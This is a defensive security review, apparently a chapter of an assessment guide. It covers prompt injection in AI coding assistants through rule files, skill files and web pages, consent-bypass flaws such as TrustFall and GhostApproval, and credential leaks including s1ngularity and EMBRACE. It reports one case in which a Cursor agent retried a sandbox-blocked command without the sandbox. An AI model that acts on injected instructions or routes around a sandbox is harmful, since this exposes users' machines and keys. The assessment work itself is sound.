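*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures what outside text can make an assistant do, using a test system called AIShellJack. Developers download rule files to tell an assistant how to write code for a particular framework. The researchers took five of these files from a popular public collection and matched each to a real project: one in TypeScript, two in Python, one in C++ and one browser extension. They added one hostile task at a time to a rule file, asked the assistant to tidy up the project according to the rules, and logged every command it ran within three minutes.

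The 314 hostile tasks came from Atomic Red Team, an open-source library that security teams use to check whether their defences detect attacks. They covered 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. The injected text usually described the intended effect in neutral technical language and left the model to work out the command. The researchers tested Cursor 1.2.2 and Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102, both from mid-2025, and set them to run every command without asking.

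When Cursor chose the model automatically, the attacks succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of cases, depending on the project. The researchers also compared editors and models on the TypeScript project.

| Editor and model | Attacks that succeeded |
| :-- | :-- |
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% or 73.9% (the paper gives both) |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
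| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

This is where the often-quoted range of 41% to 84% comes from. The same Gemini model resisted attacks far less in Cursor than in Copilot, so part of the resistance must come from the program around the model, perhaps from its built-in instructions or how it presents rule files.

A run counted as a success if the logged commands overlapped enough with the expected one, even if they didn't complete the action. Two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. They agreed with the automatic verdict 99.1% of the time and found that 89.6% of the successes had carried out the whole action. If that share holds across all the results, the top success rate of 84% drops to about 75% when only complete attacks are counted.

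Success rates varied by type of task. Attempts to explore the system succeeded in 91.1% of cases, while attempts to send data out succeeded in 55.6%. The highest rate, 93.3% for gaining initial access, is based on only three tasks in each project, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

The wording of the injected text mattered most. Liu and colleagues took 20 of the tasks and varied what the developer asked for, and between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded each time. When they varied the framing of the hostile task instead, some versions still succeeded 17 or 19 times out of 20, but one weaker version succeeded only once and another never did. A vendor's claim of near-perfect resistance could therefore reflect weak test attacks, since the same version of Cursor would have had a perfect score against the weakest framing.

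The researchers also tried to get around terminal restrictions by having the model put the hostile command into the project's source code. In 277 of 314 tests (88.2%), the file contained the hostile pattern. The researchers argue that this attack doesn't need automatic approval, because developers routinely run their own code. That is plausible, but the 88.2% covers only writing the hostile pattern to the file, and a developer still has to run the file without noticing what is in it.

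The percentages themselves are weak evidence about the tools of December 2026, because both editors and all the models have changed since the tests. They also come from a set-up with no approval prompts and no blocked commands, and each test ran only once.

The results are also limited because a rule file is supposed to contain instructions. An assistant has to follow its rule files to be useful, so AIShellJack measured how well the models could pick one bad instruction out of a file of good ones. A bug report or web page has no authority to give instructions, and a model that respects the labels on its text should be less likely to follow instructions in it. The results therefore apply to a rule file that one of the booking team's developers copied from the internet, but they don't transfer directly to the team's bug reports.

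### Skill files

Skills raise the same difficulty because they are also instructions that the assistant is meant to follow. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026) reports the largest test of them, done with the Australian toll-road company Transurban. The researchers took 471 Linux commands from Atomic Red Team and had six language models write an innocent-sounding description of each, which produced 2,826 hostile skill files. Each file presented its command as routine preparation for the real work. The researchers then asked Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3 Flash, and Qwen Code, running Qwen3 Coder Plus, to build a small web app in a project that contained the file. Both assistants approved their own actions.

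The paper reports that Gemini CLI was "exploited" in 95.5% to 96.1% of runs and Qwen Code in 71.6% to 74.0%. Which model had written the description made little difference.

In these figures, a run counted as exploited even if the assistant only announced that it would execute the command. The researchers also looked for evidence that the command had actually executed, and found it in one of 5,629 runs.

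They attribute this to their test environment. Each run stopped after 120 seconds and the sandbox tended towards read-only, so an assistant would typically announce the command and then run out of time. That may well be right, but in their preliminary runs 120 seconds was enough for both assistants to either invoke the command or decline it. Whatever the reason, the study shows that the model agreed to the request, not how often harm would have followed. AIShellJack logged real commands, so it would be a mistake to compare the two and conclude that attacks have risen from 84% to 96%.

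The Qwen figure is also less certain than it looks. Three small language models judged the transcripts by majority vote. Individually, they would have put Qwen Code's rate at 22.4%, 72.3% and 94.8%, and their agreement was no better than chance. Qwen Code's transcripts were hard to classify because it often mentioned the hostile step and then moved on without committing to it. One of the researchers labelled a sample without seeing the votes, which gave a rate of 70.9%, plus or minus about five points. The majority verdict therefore seems sound on average, but relying on a single judge could have produced a very different rate.

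How the attacks failed may be the most useful result for an assessor. Either assistant recognised the step as a danger in only 1.99% of all runs. Most of the other failures were accidents, in which the assistant never mentioned the step or moved past it, so the same attack may succeed later. Qwen Code also rejected 74 steps as irrelevant to building a web app, which Gemini CLI never did. This might explain part of their difference on commands that send data out, where Gemini CLI agreed in 95.5% of runs and Qwen Code in 38.5%.

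Hostile skills also exist outside the laboratory. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, scanned 3,984 published skills for the security company Snyk, mostly from the marketplace ClawHub. People have quoted three of their numbers as if they meant the same thing:

- 76 skills (1.9%) were malicious, as confirmed by a person.
- 534 skills (13.4%) had at least one issue that the scanner rated critical, most often a suspicious download.
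- 1,467 skills (36.8%) had an issue at another level, such as careless handling of passwords.

The scanner flagged prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub's skills, but in 91% of the 76 confirmed malicious ones. All 76 contained malicious code. The researchers explain that the injected text prepares the assistant to accept code that a person would normally reject. Eight of the 76 were still available for download when Snyk published its findings in February 2026.

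The count of 76 misses some malicious skills because Snyk didn't have time to review every skill the scanner had flagged. It also includes copies of the same skill under different names, which inflates the total. One party alone had uploaded more than 40 near-identical skills. Another team, whose results Yang and colleagues cite, confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. The share found depends on the marketplace and the method.

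Snyk also says that its critical-level detectors catch 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills. But its researchers found those skills by reviewing what the detectors had flagged, so the figure doesn't measure how many malicious skills the detectors missed. None of the 100 most popular skills on another marketplace, skills.sh, had a critical issue. But popularity is poor protection, because attackers can inflate download counts.

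Ordinary code scanners don't help much here because they look for flaws in source code, and *SkillGate* (2026) points out that a skill is mostly plain text. It proposes a filter that classifies each skill before the assistant can load it. Such a filter can only check what is in the file at the time. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' scan, 2.9% of ClawHub's skills relied on outside addresses for code or instructions, and whoever controls such an address can change the content after the review.

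### Do better models solve the problem?

Abu calls the weakness "intrinsic" and expects it to keep resurfacing, which is close to the earlier claim that its cause is architectural. Aim's parent business sells protection against the weakness, so the company has a reason to make this claim. But models differ in how well they resist it, and their makers are working on this, so the problem might shrink as models improve.

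Some evidence suggests that assistants can resist hostile instructions. In the skill study, Qwen Code read one of the hostile scripts, flagged it as a security concern and did not run it, while Gemini CLI displayed a message that it would run the command because the project's guidelines required it. Embrace The Red found that models often refused instructions written in invisible characters. The Stack reports that GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant model in his tests, but could still trick it reliably. In AIShellJack, the same model followed 52% to 69% of the hostile tasks.

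These results don't show whether models are getting better or worse at resisting attacks. In 2025, 41% of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro in Copilot succeeded, and in 2026 about 96% of those on the newer Gemini 3 Flash in Gemini CLI did. But Flash is a smaller model, and the two studies used different programs, wording and definitions of success. Measuring progress would require running the same attacks through the same program on successive models. Neither AIShellJack nor the skill study did that, and neither included the strongest models of late 2026.

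There is good support for calling the problem "architectural" in the sense that nothing in the design guarantees that the model will ignore outside instructions. That follows from how the model processes its tokens, and better training does not change it. The word can also mean that attacks will keep succeeding most of the time, but the evidence for that is weak. In AIShellJack, the number of successful attacks ranged from 0 to 19 out of 20 when only the framing changed, so a high success rate is not inevitable.

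Even a low success rate may be too high, because an outsider can keep trying. Suppose a future model follows the instructions in one hostile bug report in 100. If a stranger files 100 different ones and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and somebody might notice 100 strange reports. But the booking team's repository is public, so anyone can file reports for free.

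The makers of Cursor and Copilot could fix the flaws in these assistants more dependably than by improving the model, by preventing the assistant from writing certain files without the user's approval. The model would still be vulnerable, but that weakness could no longer lead to code execution in this way. An assessor should therefore expect a resistant model to make attacks rarer, but rely on the surrounding program for any protection that must work every time.

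### Measuring resistance in one's own set-up

A team can still learn from testing its own assistant, as long as it doesn't read too much into a good result. Like the startup recording, the test should run on a disposable machine, and the planted request should have a harmless effect that is easy to detect, such as creating an empty file. The assessor puts the request into each kind of content from the inventory, since a model may act on it in a rule file but not in a web page. The assistant should run in the mode the team uses.

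A test should count as a success only if the effect occurred. Yang and colleagues confirmed only one execution, which shows how much a transcript can differ from what happened on the machine, and the differences among their three judges show how much readings of a transcript can vary. A log of processes and changed files avoids both problems.

The number of runs also matters. If the attack fails in all 20 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate all 20 would fail about 5% of the time. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a successful attack, and the result still covers only the wording tested. The assessor should vary the wording and record it along with the assistant and model versions, so that anyone who repeats the test after an update can tell whether anything has improved.

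## Checking whether the user's consent is real

A team can't rely on the model to refuse every hostile instruction, so asking the user for permission is often the last check before an outsider's code runs. If the user can't refuse in time or doesn't know what approval would allow, the check fails and the result is consent bypass.

A user's consent may not be real if the assistant acts before the user answers, if the prompt omits what the user is authorising, or if it names the wrong file. Vendors accept that the first is a flaw, but they disagree with researchers and with one another about the other two.

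### Actions that run before the answer

After Check Point reported the hooks flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic rewrote the trust dialog to warn that commands in a project's MCP file might run. Donenfeld and Vanunu thought this warning would make it much harder to get users to accept a malicious project, so they looked for a way to run those commands without the user's consent.

Two Claude Code settings approve a project's MCP servers in advance. One approves every server the project defines, and the other approves servers by name. Teams use them so that developers who clone a project get the same database and GitHub tools without manual setup. But the project's own settings file could contain these settings, so a project could define a server and also approve it. When researchers started Claude Code in such a project, the server's command ran immediately and opened a calculator on top of the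 trust dialog, before they had answered it.

Claude Code let a project approve its own MCP servers, and it acted on that approval before asking the user. The researchers reported the flaw on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic fixed only the timing on 22 September. Since then, MCP servers have had to wait for the user's answer, whatever the project's settings contain. A project could still approve its own servers in advance, so that they started once the user said yes, and this became the subject of TrustFall.

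This flaw is CVE-2025-59536. Some accounts also give that number to the hooks flaw, but the advisories don't support this. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) describes code that ran before the user accepted the trust dialog, whereas the hook ran afterwards. NIST's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025) gives the same description and the same fixed version, 1.0.111. The hooks flaw has a separate GitLab advisory, which lists no CVE and an earlier fixed version, 1.0.87. Neither CVE entry mentions MCP, but the dates in Donenfeld and Vanunu's timeline tie the number to the MCP flaw. An assessor who confuses the two flaws could wrongly conclude that version 1.0.111 stopped hooks from running after the user accepted the dialog.

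A later flaw let a project suppress the trust dialog entirely. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), Claude Code determined the permission mode from the settings files before deciding whether to show the dialog. If a project's settings selected bypassPermissions, a mode that skips approval prompts, a user opening the project for the first time saw no trust dialog and then few approval prompts. GitLab classifies the cause as reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision, which would describe the MCP flaw equally well.

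Anthropic fixed the missing trust dialog in version 2.1.53. Adversa AI's list of patches reports that this version also stopped projects from selecting bypassPermissions mode, but another table in the same analysis, which mainly covers version 2.1.129, shows that they still could. In version 2.1.129, the user got a second warning, in red, with "No, exit" as the default. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* confirms that bypassPermissions took effect from any settings file before version 2.1.257, and that a project's files can no longer select it. An assessor who finds a version between 2.1.53 and 2.1.257 should record that the trust dialog appears but that a project's files can still select bypassPermissions.

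The startup recording, in which nobody answers the dialog, would have caught the MCP flaw if the test project had contained a server and its approval. The tester also needs to confirm that the dialog appears, using a project whose settings try to turn it off, because the recording would have missed the flaw in which no dialog appeared.

### Questions that leave out what they authorise

TrustFall, published by Adversa AI on 7 May 2026, examines what happens after a user agrees to trust a project folder. Adversa AI tested Claude Code in depth and checked the command-line versions of Gemini, Cursor and Copilot for the same behaviour. In all four, a project could both define an MCP server and approve it. The server started as soon as the user trusted the folder, before any request from the model. The trust prompt defaulted to yes in all four, so pressing Enter was enough to trust the folder.

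The tools differed in how much the user could learn from the dialog.

| Assistant | Does the trust dialog mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? | Is yes the default? |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

Gemini CLI gave the most information, but the names it lists come from the project, so an attacker can choose them. Adversa AI expects an attacker to pick something ordinary, such as "linter" (a program that checks code for mistakes). A user who reads that name learns that a program will start but not what it will do. Showing the command as well would make the dialog harder to abuse, though the command might only point to a script that the user would also have to read.

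Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog warned that the project's MCP file could execute code and offered a third choice: trust the folder but leave MCP servers off. The newer dialog gives users less information and drops the third choice. It asks "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and explains that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here", which understates the reach of an MCP server because the server isn't limited to the folder. Developers who want the assistant to explain a stranger's code without running the stranger's MCP servers can no longer choose that in the dialog.

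Adversa AI also objects that Claude Code gave a red warning for bypassPermissions but none for the settings that approve MCP servers. In bypassPermissions mode the model still has to take a harmful action, while an approved server starts without the model doing anything. Anthropic replied that the two settings concern different surfaces, and that an extra layer of defence on one doesn't mean the other lacks a boundary. That may explain how the difference arose, but a user who has seen a red warning for one dangerous setting could reasonably take the absence of a warning for another as a sign that it is safe.

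A project's settings can also include allow rules, which approve particular tool calls in advance. Anthropic confirms that committed allow rules take effect once the user trusts the folder, and the user then sees no approval prompt for those calls. Including the hooks and environment variables described earlier, at least four kinds of permission depend on the trust dialog, and its text in version 2.1.129 named none of them.

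According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code asks for approval in interactive sessions before it uses MCP servers from a project's file, in addition to showing the trust dialog. This prompt is probably older than TrustFall rather than a fix for it, because the two settings that approve servers in advance would otherwise have had no purpose. The documentation also states that Claude Code ignores approvals committed to a repository "in an untrusted folder", which implies that it accepts them once the user trusts the folder. If so, a project can still approve its own servers, and the extra prompt never appears.

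An assessor can test whether a version still has this gap by using a project with a harmless MCP server and a committed setting that approves it. The gap is still open if the server starts without further confirmation after the assessor accepts the trust dialog. The same test works for the other three tools, whose dialogs may have changed since May.

Anthropic has tightened one related rule. Adversa AI warned that a hostile project could include a local settings file, which is meant to hold one user's own choices. Since version 2.1.207, Claude Code has waited for the user to trust the folder before applying server approvals from that file. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier versions applied them even in a folder the user had never trusted, if Git wasn't tracking the file. A project delivered as a zip archive could have met that condition.

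Adversa AI would prefer Claude Code to ignore server approvals and "allow" rules that come from any file inside a project. It also wants Claude Code to ask separately about MCP servers, with "no" as the default, and to require a one-time approval for each new server. Organisations can achieve part of this with managed settings, which override the project's, but few seem to do so. In Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, Alex Polyakov, said the company hadn't often seen secure managed configurations and had instead seen the opposite.

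Adversa AI suggests an empty list of approved server names in managed settings, to keep out every server a project defines. This advice also needs testing before anyone relies on it. Anthropic says Claude Code normally combines lists from different settings files, so an empty list may not cancel the names a project adds. For a project from an unknown source, a developer can instead start Claude Code with its strict MCP option, which loads only the servers named at startup.

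### Prompts that name the wrong file

A careful user can assume the worst when an approval prompt is vague, but that caution doesn't help when the prompt is specific and wrong. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, describes wrong prompts, and some that appeared late or not at all, in six assistants: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf.

The flaw involves symbolic links. A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, so a program that writes to the link changes the other file. Developers use links for ordinary purposes, such as sharing one settings file between two folders. Git recreates links when somebody clones a repository, so they can reach a developer without the zip file or USB stick that the hostile Git settings described earlier depend on.

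Wiz prepared a project containing a link that was named like an ordinary settings file but led to a sensitive file in the user's home folder. The project's introductory text included an instruction to change the settings. When a developer asked the assistant to set up the project, the assistant changed the sensitive file. One such file lists the keys accepted for remote login, so the change let an outsider log in to the machine without a password. Another contains commands that run whenever the user opens a terminal.

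In several of the tools, the model had detected the problem. Claude Code's reasoning identified the file as a link to a different configuration file, but the program asked the user only whether to edit "project_settings.json". It built the question from the link's name and did not use the model's finding, so a model better at detecting the problem would not have helped the user here.

Programmers have known the remedy for decades. Before asking for approval, the program should follow the link to the real file, check whether that file is inside the project and show its full location. Wiz recommends an explicit warning if the file is outside. After the user answers, the program has to write to the file it showed rather than follow the link again, because someone could have changed the link in the meantime.

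The six assistants also differed in whether the user could stop the write at all.

| Assistant | What the user saw | Could the user stop the write? | Response by 8 July 2026 |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Cursor | A proposed change under the link's name | Yes | Fixed in version 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Google Antigravity | A permission dialog with the link's name | Yes | Fixed on 22 May |
| Claude Code | An approval prompt with the link's name | Yes | Rejected the report; later versions warn about links |
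| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button after the write | No | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958) |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons after the write | No | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |
| Augment | No question and no Undo button | No | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |

*GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Augment and Windsurf users were still potentially exposed. A team that uses either assistant should test its installed version.

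In Cursor, Antigravity and Claude Code, showing the user the real file in the prompt would be enough to make their consent real. In Windsurf, it would only tell the user sooner about a write that had already happened, so the maker also has to delay the write until the user answers. Windsurf's buttons look the same as those of a prompt that blocks the write, so an assessor can tell the difference only by checking the file on disk while the buttons are still on the screen.

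Undo is a poor substitute for consent because some files take effect at once. A login key, for example, works as soon as it is saved. If the user reads for a minute before clicking Reject, an outsider has had a minute to log in, and restoring the file does not reverse what the outsider did. Undo is more reasonable for a source file that runs only when the developer runs it, but Cursor's CurXecute flaw showed that it isn't safe for every file in a project.

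Once an assistant has read a file, the user cannot undo it. Wiz placed a link to a file of fake AWS credentials in a project and asked Augment about AWS keys. Augment followed the link without asking permission, displayed the contents and reported that the project had a hard-coded key. If the keys had been real, they would have entered the conversation from a file the user had never offered.

A prompt can also contain the right information but hide it. Adversa AI describes a technique called DeepJack, in which a web-style link opens Cursor's dialog for installing an MCP server. The dialog includes the command, but the command scrolls out of its field before the user approves it.

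### The dispute over responsibility

Anthropic rejected both TrustFall and GhostApproval as outside its threat model, which is a maker's statement of which attacks its product should withstand. On TrustFall, it held that the user's yes covers the full project configuration. On GhostApproval, it argued that the user had trusted the directory and then approved the edit, so Claude Code had not crossed any boundary.

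This position has some merit. Once a user trusts a project in Claude Code, the project can run hooks, which give an attacker an easier option than a misleading link. A single boundary is also simple to explain and test. A dialog that tried to list every way a project could run code would always miss some, as Datadog Security Labs found with environment variables. Longer warnings might not help either. Adversa AI compares the trust dialog to one that developers click through dozens of times a week, and neither company tested whether better text would make users refuse hostile projects more often.

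Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may decide where the boundary lies, but complains that users don't know what they are agreeing to when they cross it, because "trust this folder" sounds like a judgement about the code inside the folder, not permission for that code to read everything outside it. Wiz makes a similar argument about the approval prompt, where the user's consent is "formally present but substantively empty". Wiz doesn't give a final answer, but says a "majority" of the vendors fixed the problem. Only half of them, three of the six, had done so in response to the reports.

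Anthropic's record gives the critics some support. In 2025 it published the hooks flaw as a vulnerability because of the unclear warning, even though the hook ran only after the user had agreed. GitLab lists the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10, the same as for the MCP flaw that needed no consent. It is hard to see why an unclear trust dialog was a vulnerability in 2025 but outside the threat model in 2026. Anthropic could answer that in 2025 it misleadingly told users that files would be executed only "with your permission", while it now tells them that Claude Code will execute files. But Anthropic used a more informative dialog between those two versions, then replaced it.

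The folder's contents may also change after the user has trusted it. Anthropic explains that Claude Code saves the trust decision for each folder, except when someone starts it directly in the home directory. Suppose one of the booking team's developers trusted the website's folder in January, and in June an attacker uses a colleague's stolen account to add a link to it. The link didn't exist in January, so the developer's decision to trust the folder is little evidence of consent to it. The approval prompt is then the developer's only decision about the link, so it has to name the right file.

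Anthropic did more about links than its threat model required. Wiz submitted its report on 14 February 2026, and Anthropic rejected it a day later. Wiz then found that versions from 2.1.173 follow links and warn before writing to sensitive files, and asked whether its report had led to the change. On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that the warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report, after an internal review. An earlier refusal to comment had been an automatic reply.

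If so, Wiz didn't prompt the warning. But Wiz's list gives 2.1.42 for Claude Code, a later version that should already have had the warning. Perhaps the first warning didn't cover the case Wiz tested, or Wiz recorded the wrong version. The public accounts don't explain the discrepancy, so an assessor shouldn't assume that every version since 2.1.32 gives an adequate warning.

The trust dialog in TrustFall leaves information out, but a team can make up for that with a rule that trusting a project means running its code. The GhostApproval prompts gave false information, and users could make up for that only by checking every file for links before each edit. Anthropic's argument about responsibility therefore seems fairly strong for the trust dialog but weak for the approval prompts.

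The assessed risk doesn't depend on whether the behaviour is classed as a vulnerability or as intended. Vendors don't usually issue a CVE for behaviour they consider intended, so vulnerability scanners won't report it. TrustFall has no CVE, and only two of the six GhostApproval findings had one by 8 July. The assessor should record what the user could see and prevent, and note the vendor's position separately.

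### Questions to ask of any dialog

An assessor can answer most of these questions with a harmless test project on a disposable machine.

1. Has anything already happened while the question is on the screen? The assessor leaves it unanswered and checks for new processes and changed files. Accept and Reject buttons prove nothing by themselves.
2. Can the project answer the question or make it disappear? The test project should contain every setting that approves servers, allows tool calls or changes the permission mode.
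3. Does the text identify what will run or change? For a program, the user needs the full command, including any part that doesn't fit in the window. For a file, the user needs its real location after the program has followed any links.
4. What else does a yes permit? A trust dialog may start servers and hooks, and it may also switch off approval prompts that the user expects to see later.
5. What happens if a tired user presses Enter? The safer default is no. It also helps if the user can accept part of the request, such as opening a project with its MCP servers off.
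6. How long does the yes last, and does it survive a change? In Claude Code, approval for file edits ends with the session, but Anthropic notes that "don't ask again" for a shell command applies to future sessions anywhere in the repository. Permission to run the tests then covers whatever somebody later adds to the tests. Codex's review of hooks is stricter, because a changed definition needs a new approval.
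7. Who answers? For Claude Code's Auto mode, the assessor should ask whether the reviewing model receives the file's real location or only the link's name. If a session runs with no user present, there may be no question at all.

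## Tracing which credentials can leak

Nobody can take back a key once an outsider has copied it, whereas a user can reverse most changes to a file. The booking team's inventory lists the credentials on each machine. For each credential, the assessor now has to work out how it could leave the machine, what a thief could do with it, and for how long.

Credentials leave in three ways:

- A program on the machine reads the credential and sends it to an outsider.
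- The assistant sends the credential in one of its own requests.
- Somebody publishes it by mistake, usually along with code.

Each way a credential can leak needs its own check. For example, a sandbox may stop a test script from reading a key, but it can't stop a developer from committing that key to a public repository.

### Where credentials sit

Environment variables are the easiest place to look, because the programs a developer starts inherit them. Cloud tools keep their keys in a hidden folder inside the home folder, and SSH, the standard way to log in to remote machines, keeps private keys in another hidden folder there. Many projects keep database passwords in a file called .env, and the files that list MCP servers often contain keys for the services behind them. Browsers store session cookies, which keep a user signed in to a website. Someone who copies a valid cookie may be able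 to use the account without the password.

The same credential is often in several of these places. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analyzed data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack in which malicious npm packages searched machines for secrets. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, found 33,185 different secrets in what the attackers had collected from 6,943 machines. At least 3,760 still worked, and each of those appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell profiles, build outputs, editor settings and tool caches. CI runners made up 59% of the machines, so a typical laptop may look different. GitGuardian thinks the real numbers are higher because the malware didn't reach the folders where assistants keep their memory.

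An assessor should therefore search the whole machine for each key's value, not just the file where the key belongs. The assistant shouldn't run this search, because its commands and their output would end up in the saved session record and in the text sent to the model.

### A key sent to the wrong address

The third flaw that Check Point found in Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852, leaked an API key through the assistant's own requests. A project's settings could change environment variables, including ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, which holds the address Claude Code sends its API requests to. Donenfeld and Vanunu pointed it at a program on their own machine to watch the traffic. Claude Code sent several requests before they had interacted with the trust dialog, and every request included their full API key.

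An attack would have worked like this:

1. An outsider puts the address of their own server in a project's settings.
2. A developer clones the project and starts Claude Code in its folder.
3. Claude Code reads the settings, prepares its first requests and adds the developer's key, as it does in any session.
4. The outsider's server receives the requests and records the key, while the trust dialog is still waiting for an answer.

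The developer could then refuse to trust the project, but the key would already be gone.

This leak needs no code execution because the outsider supplies only an address. Claude Code has to send the key with each request, and the flaw changed only where the requests went. Protections that act on commands, such as Claude Code's sandbox and the setting that strips credentials, therefore could not prevent the leak. Encrypting the connection doesn't help either, because the outsider's server receives the request.

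An assessor who logged only new processes during startup would also have missed the flaw. The assessor needs to log network connections too, and check whether the assistant contacts any address taken from the project before someone answers the dialog.

The early requests also contained file names and recent commit messages. If the project belongs to a stranger, the stranger already knows these. But if the hostile setting arrives in a change to a company's private repository, the names and messages may reveal what the company is working on.

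Anthropic fixed the flaw by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust dialog before it sends any API request. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* lists 2.0.65 as the fixed version. Donenfeld and Vanunu date the fix to 28 December 2025, but the later version 2.0.71 was already out by 16 December. An assessor can avoid the discrepancy by requiring a version released in 2026.

Neither account mentions a limit on the address that a trusted project can set. The assessor should assume, until a test with a dummy key shows otherwise, that a trusted project can control where the key is sent. Other assistants need the same test if a project can change their model's address.

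### Malware that used the victims' assistants

The s1ngularity attack of August 2025 used the first route, in which a program reads credentials and sends them out. Attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool, on npm. Kurmi's *s1ngularity* (2025) reports that these versions appeared at about 22:32 UTC on 26 August and stayed up for just over five hours. Installing one ran a script that collected cryptocurrency wallets, GitHub and npm tokens, and SSH keys, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025).

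The script also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and prompted any it found to search the machine for sensitive files. This may have saved the attackers from listing every place a secret could be, but it gave them no new access, since the script already ran with the developer's privileges. SecurityWeek reports at least three versions of the malware with different prompts, so the attackers seem to have been experimenting.

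The assistants helped the malware in only some cases. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* (2025) found that 33% of the compromised systems had at least one such assistant. The malware targeted assistants on 366 systems, and on 95 of them (26%) the assistant wrote the file the prompt requested. GitGuardian suggests that many of the others refused, and some said they wouldn't run what looked like credential theft. But a missing file doesn't prove a refusal, because an assistant that wasn't signed in would also have written nothing. A refusal didn't protect the victim's other secrets, because the script also searched common locations itself.

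GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025) describes how the script then posted what it had found to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account, where anyone could copy the secrets. GitGuardian found secrets in 1,079 of these repositories. It describes them in its summary as 1,079 developer systems, but one machine could have created several repositories. New secrets kept appearing for at least nine hours after the malicious versions were removed from npm, which suggests that people were still running copies they already had.

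On 28 August the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. The GitGuardian and Wiz figures reported in SC Media's *Massive toll of Nx npm supply chain attack examined* roughly match for the first phase of the attack but differ for the second.

| Phase | GitGuardian's count | Wiz's count |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 26–27 August: malware steals secrets from machines | 2,349 secrets, about half of them valid | More than 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files |
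| 28–29 August: attackers expose private repositories | 10,767 repositories, containing 82,901 secrets, 11,168 of them valid | 6,700 repositories from 480 accounts |
| 31 August: attackers target one organisation | None given | 500 more repositories |

It isn't clear why the counts for the second phase differ. On either count, a few thousand stolen secrets exposed thousands of private repositories. By GitGuardian's count, those repositories contained about 35 times as many secrets as the malware had originally stolen.

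### Browsers inside coding tools

A web page can also read credentials and send them out if the browser lets it. Several coding tools now include a browser so the assistant can preview a website it is building or read documentation. On 29 October 2026, the company Forever Security disclosed flaws in five of these browsers under the name EMBRACE.

*Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) explains that an ordinary browser prevents a page from running commands on the computer, a local file from reading the user's other files, and a page from writing its own text in the address bar. The makers of the coding tools had loosened their browsers to make previews work, and each of the five browsers broke one of these rules.

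In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a local page could read other files on the disk. In the researchers' example, a developer asks the assistant to set up a project that looks like a financial report, and the assistant offers a link to a page in it. When the developer clicks the link, the page reads files across the disk and sends them to an attacker without any visible sign. On the researchers' machine, it collected SSH keys, .env files and npm tokens.

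Codex had no rule to keep a local page inside the project folder. VS Code and Claude Desktop did, but they applied it only to the page, not to background scripts the page could start. The attack can succeed even when the model works as intended, although users probably feel safer clicking a link that the assistant gave them.

The other two flaws are less direct. In Cursor, a web page could pass hidden instructions to the agent, which then asked to run a command that the developer could approve just by pressing Enter. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent tried again without the sandbox, although the page hadn't told it to. In GitHub Copilot, a page could display a false address, such as that of GitHub's login page, and collect the password the developer typed.

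Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, gives the status of each flaw on 30 October.

| Tool | What a page could do | Status on 30 October 2026 |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Codex | Read any file the user can read | Open; OpenAI said it was working on a fix |
| VS Code | The same, through a background script | Open; Microsoft rejected the report |
| Claude Desktop | The same, through a background script | Unclear |
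| Cursor | Lead the agent to run a command | Fixed on 1 October, with no version number given |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false address | Fixed in version 1.1.29 |

Microsoft rejected the report because the user has to trust the project's folder first, the same answer Anthropic gave to TrustFall. Anthropic also rejected Forever Security's report on Claude Desktop, filed on 23 July, but accepted a matching one that Noma Security filed a day later, so Anthropic's policy is unclear. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, told Zorz that everyone clicks "Trust" because an assistant is unusable without it. Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so it benefits from alarm about them, but Cornelißen considers the technical details well documented.

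Suppose one of the booking team's developers opens the contractor's half-finished payment page in Codex's browser. If the flaw hasn't been fixed, a hostile page could read the AWS key in the home folder. The model API key and the GitHub token are in environment variables, but developers often set these in a shell profile, which is an ordinary file that the page could also read. Until the team has confirmed a fix, it should open local pages from other people in an ordinary browser.

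### Keys published by mistake

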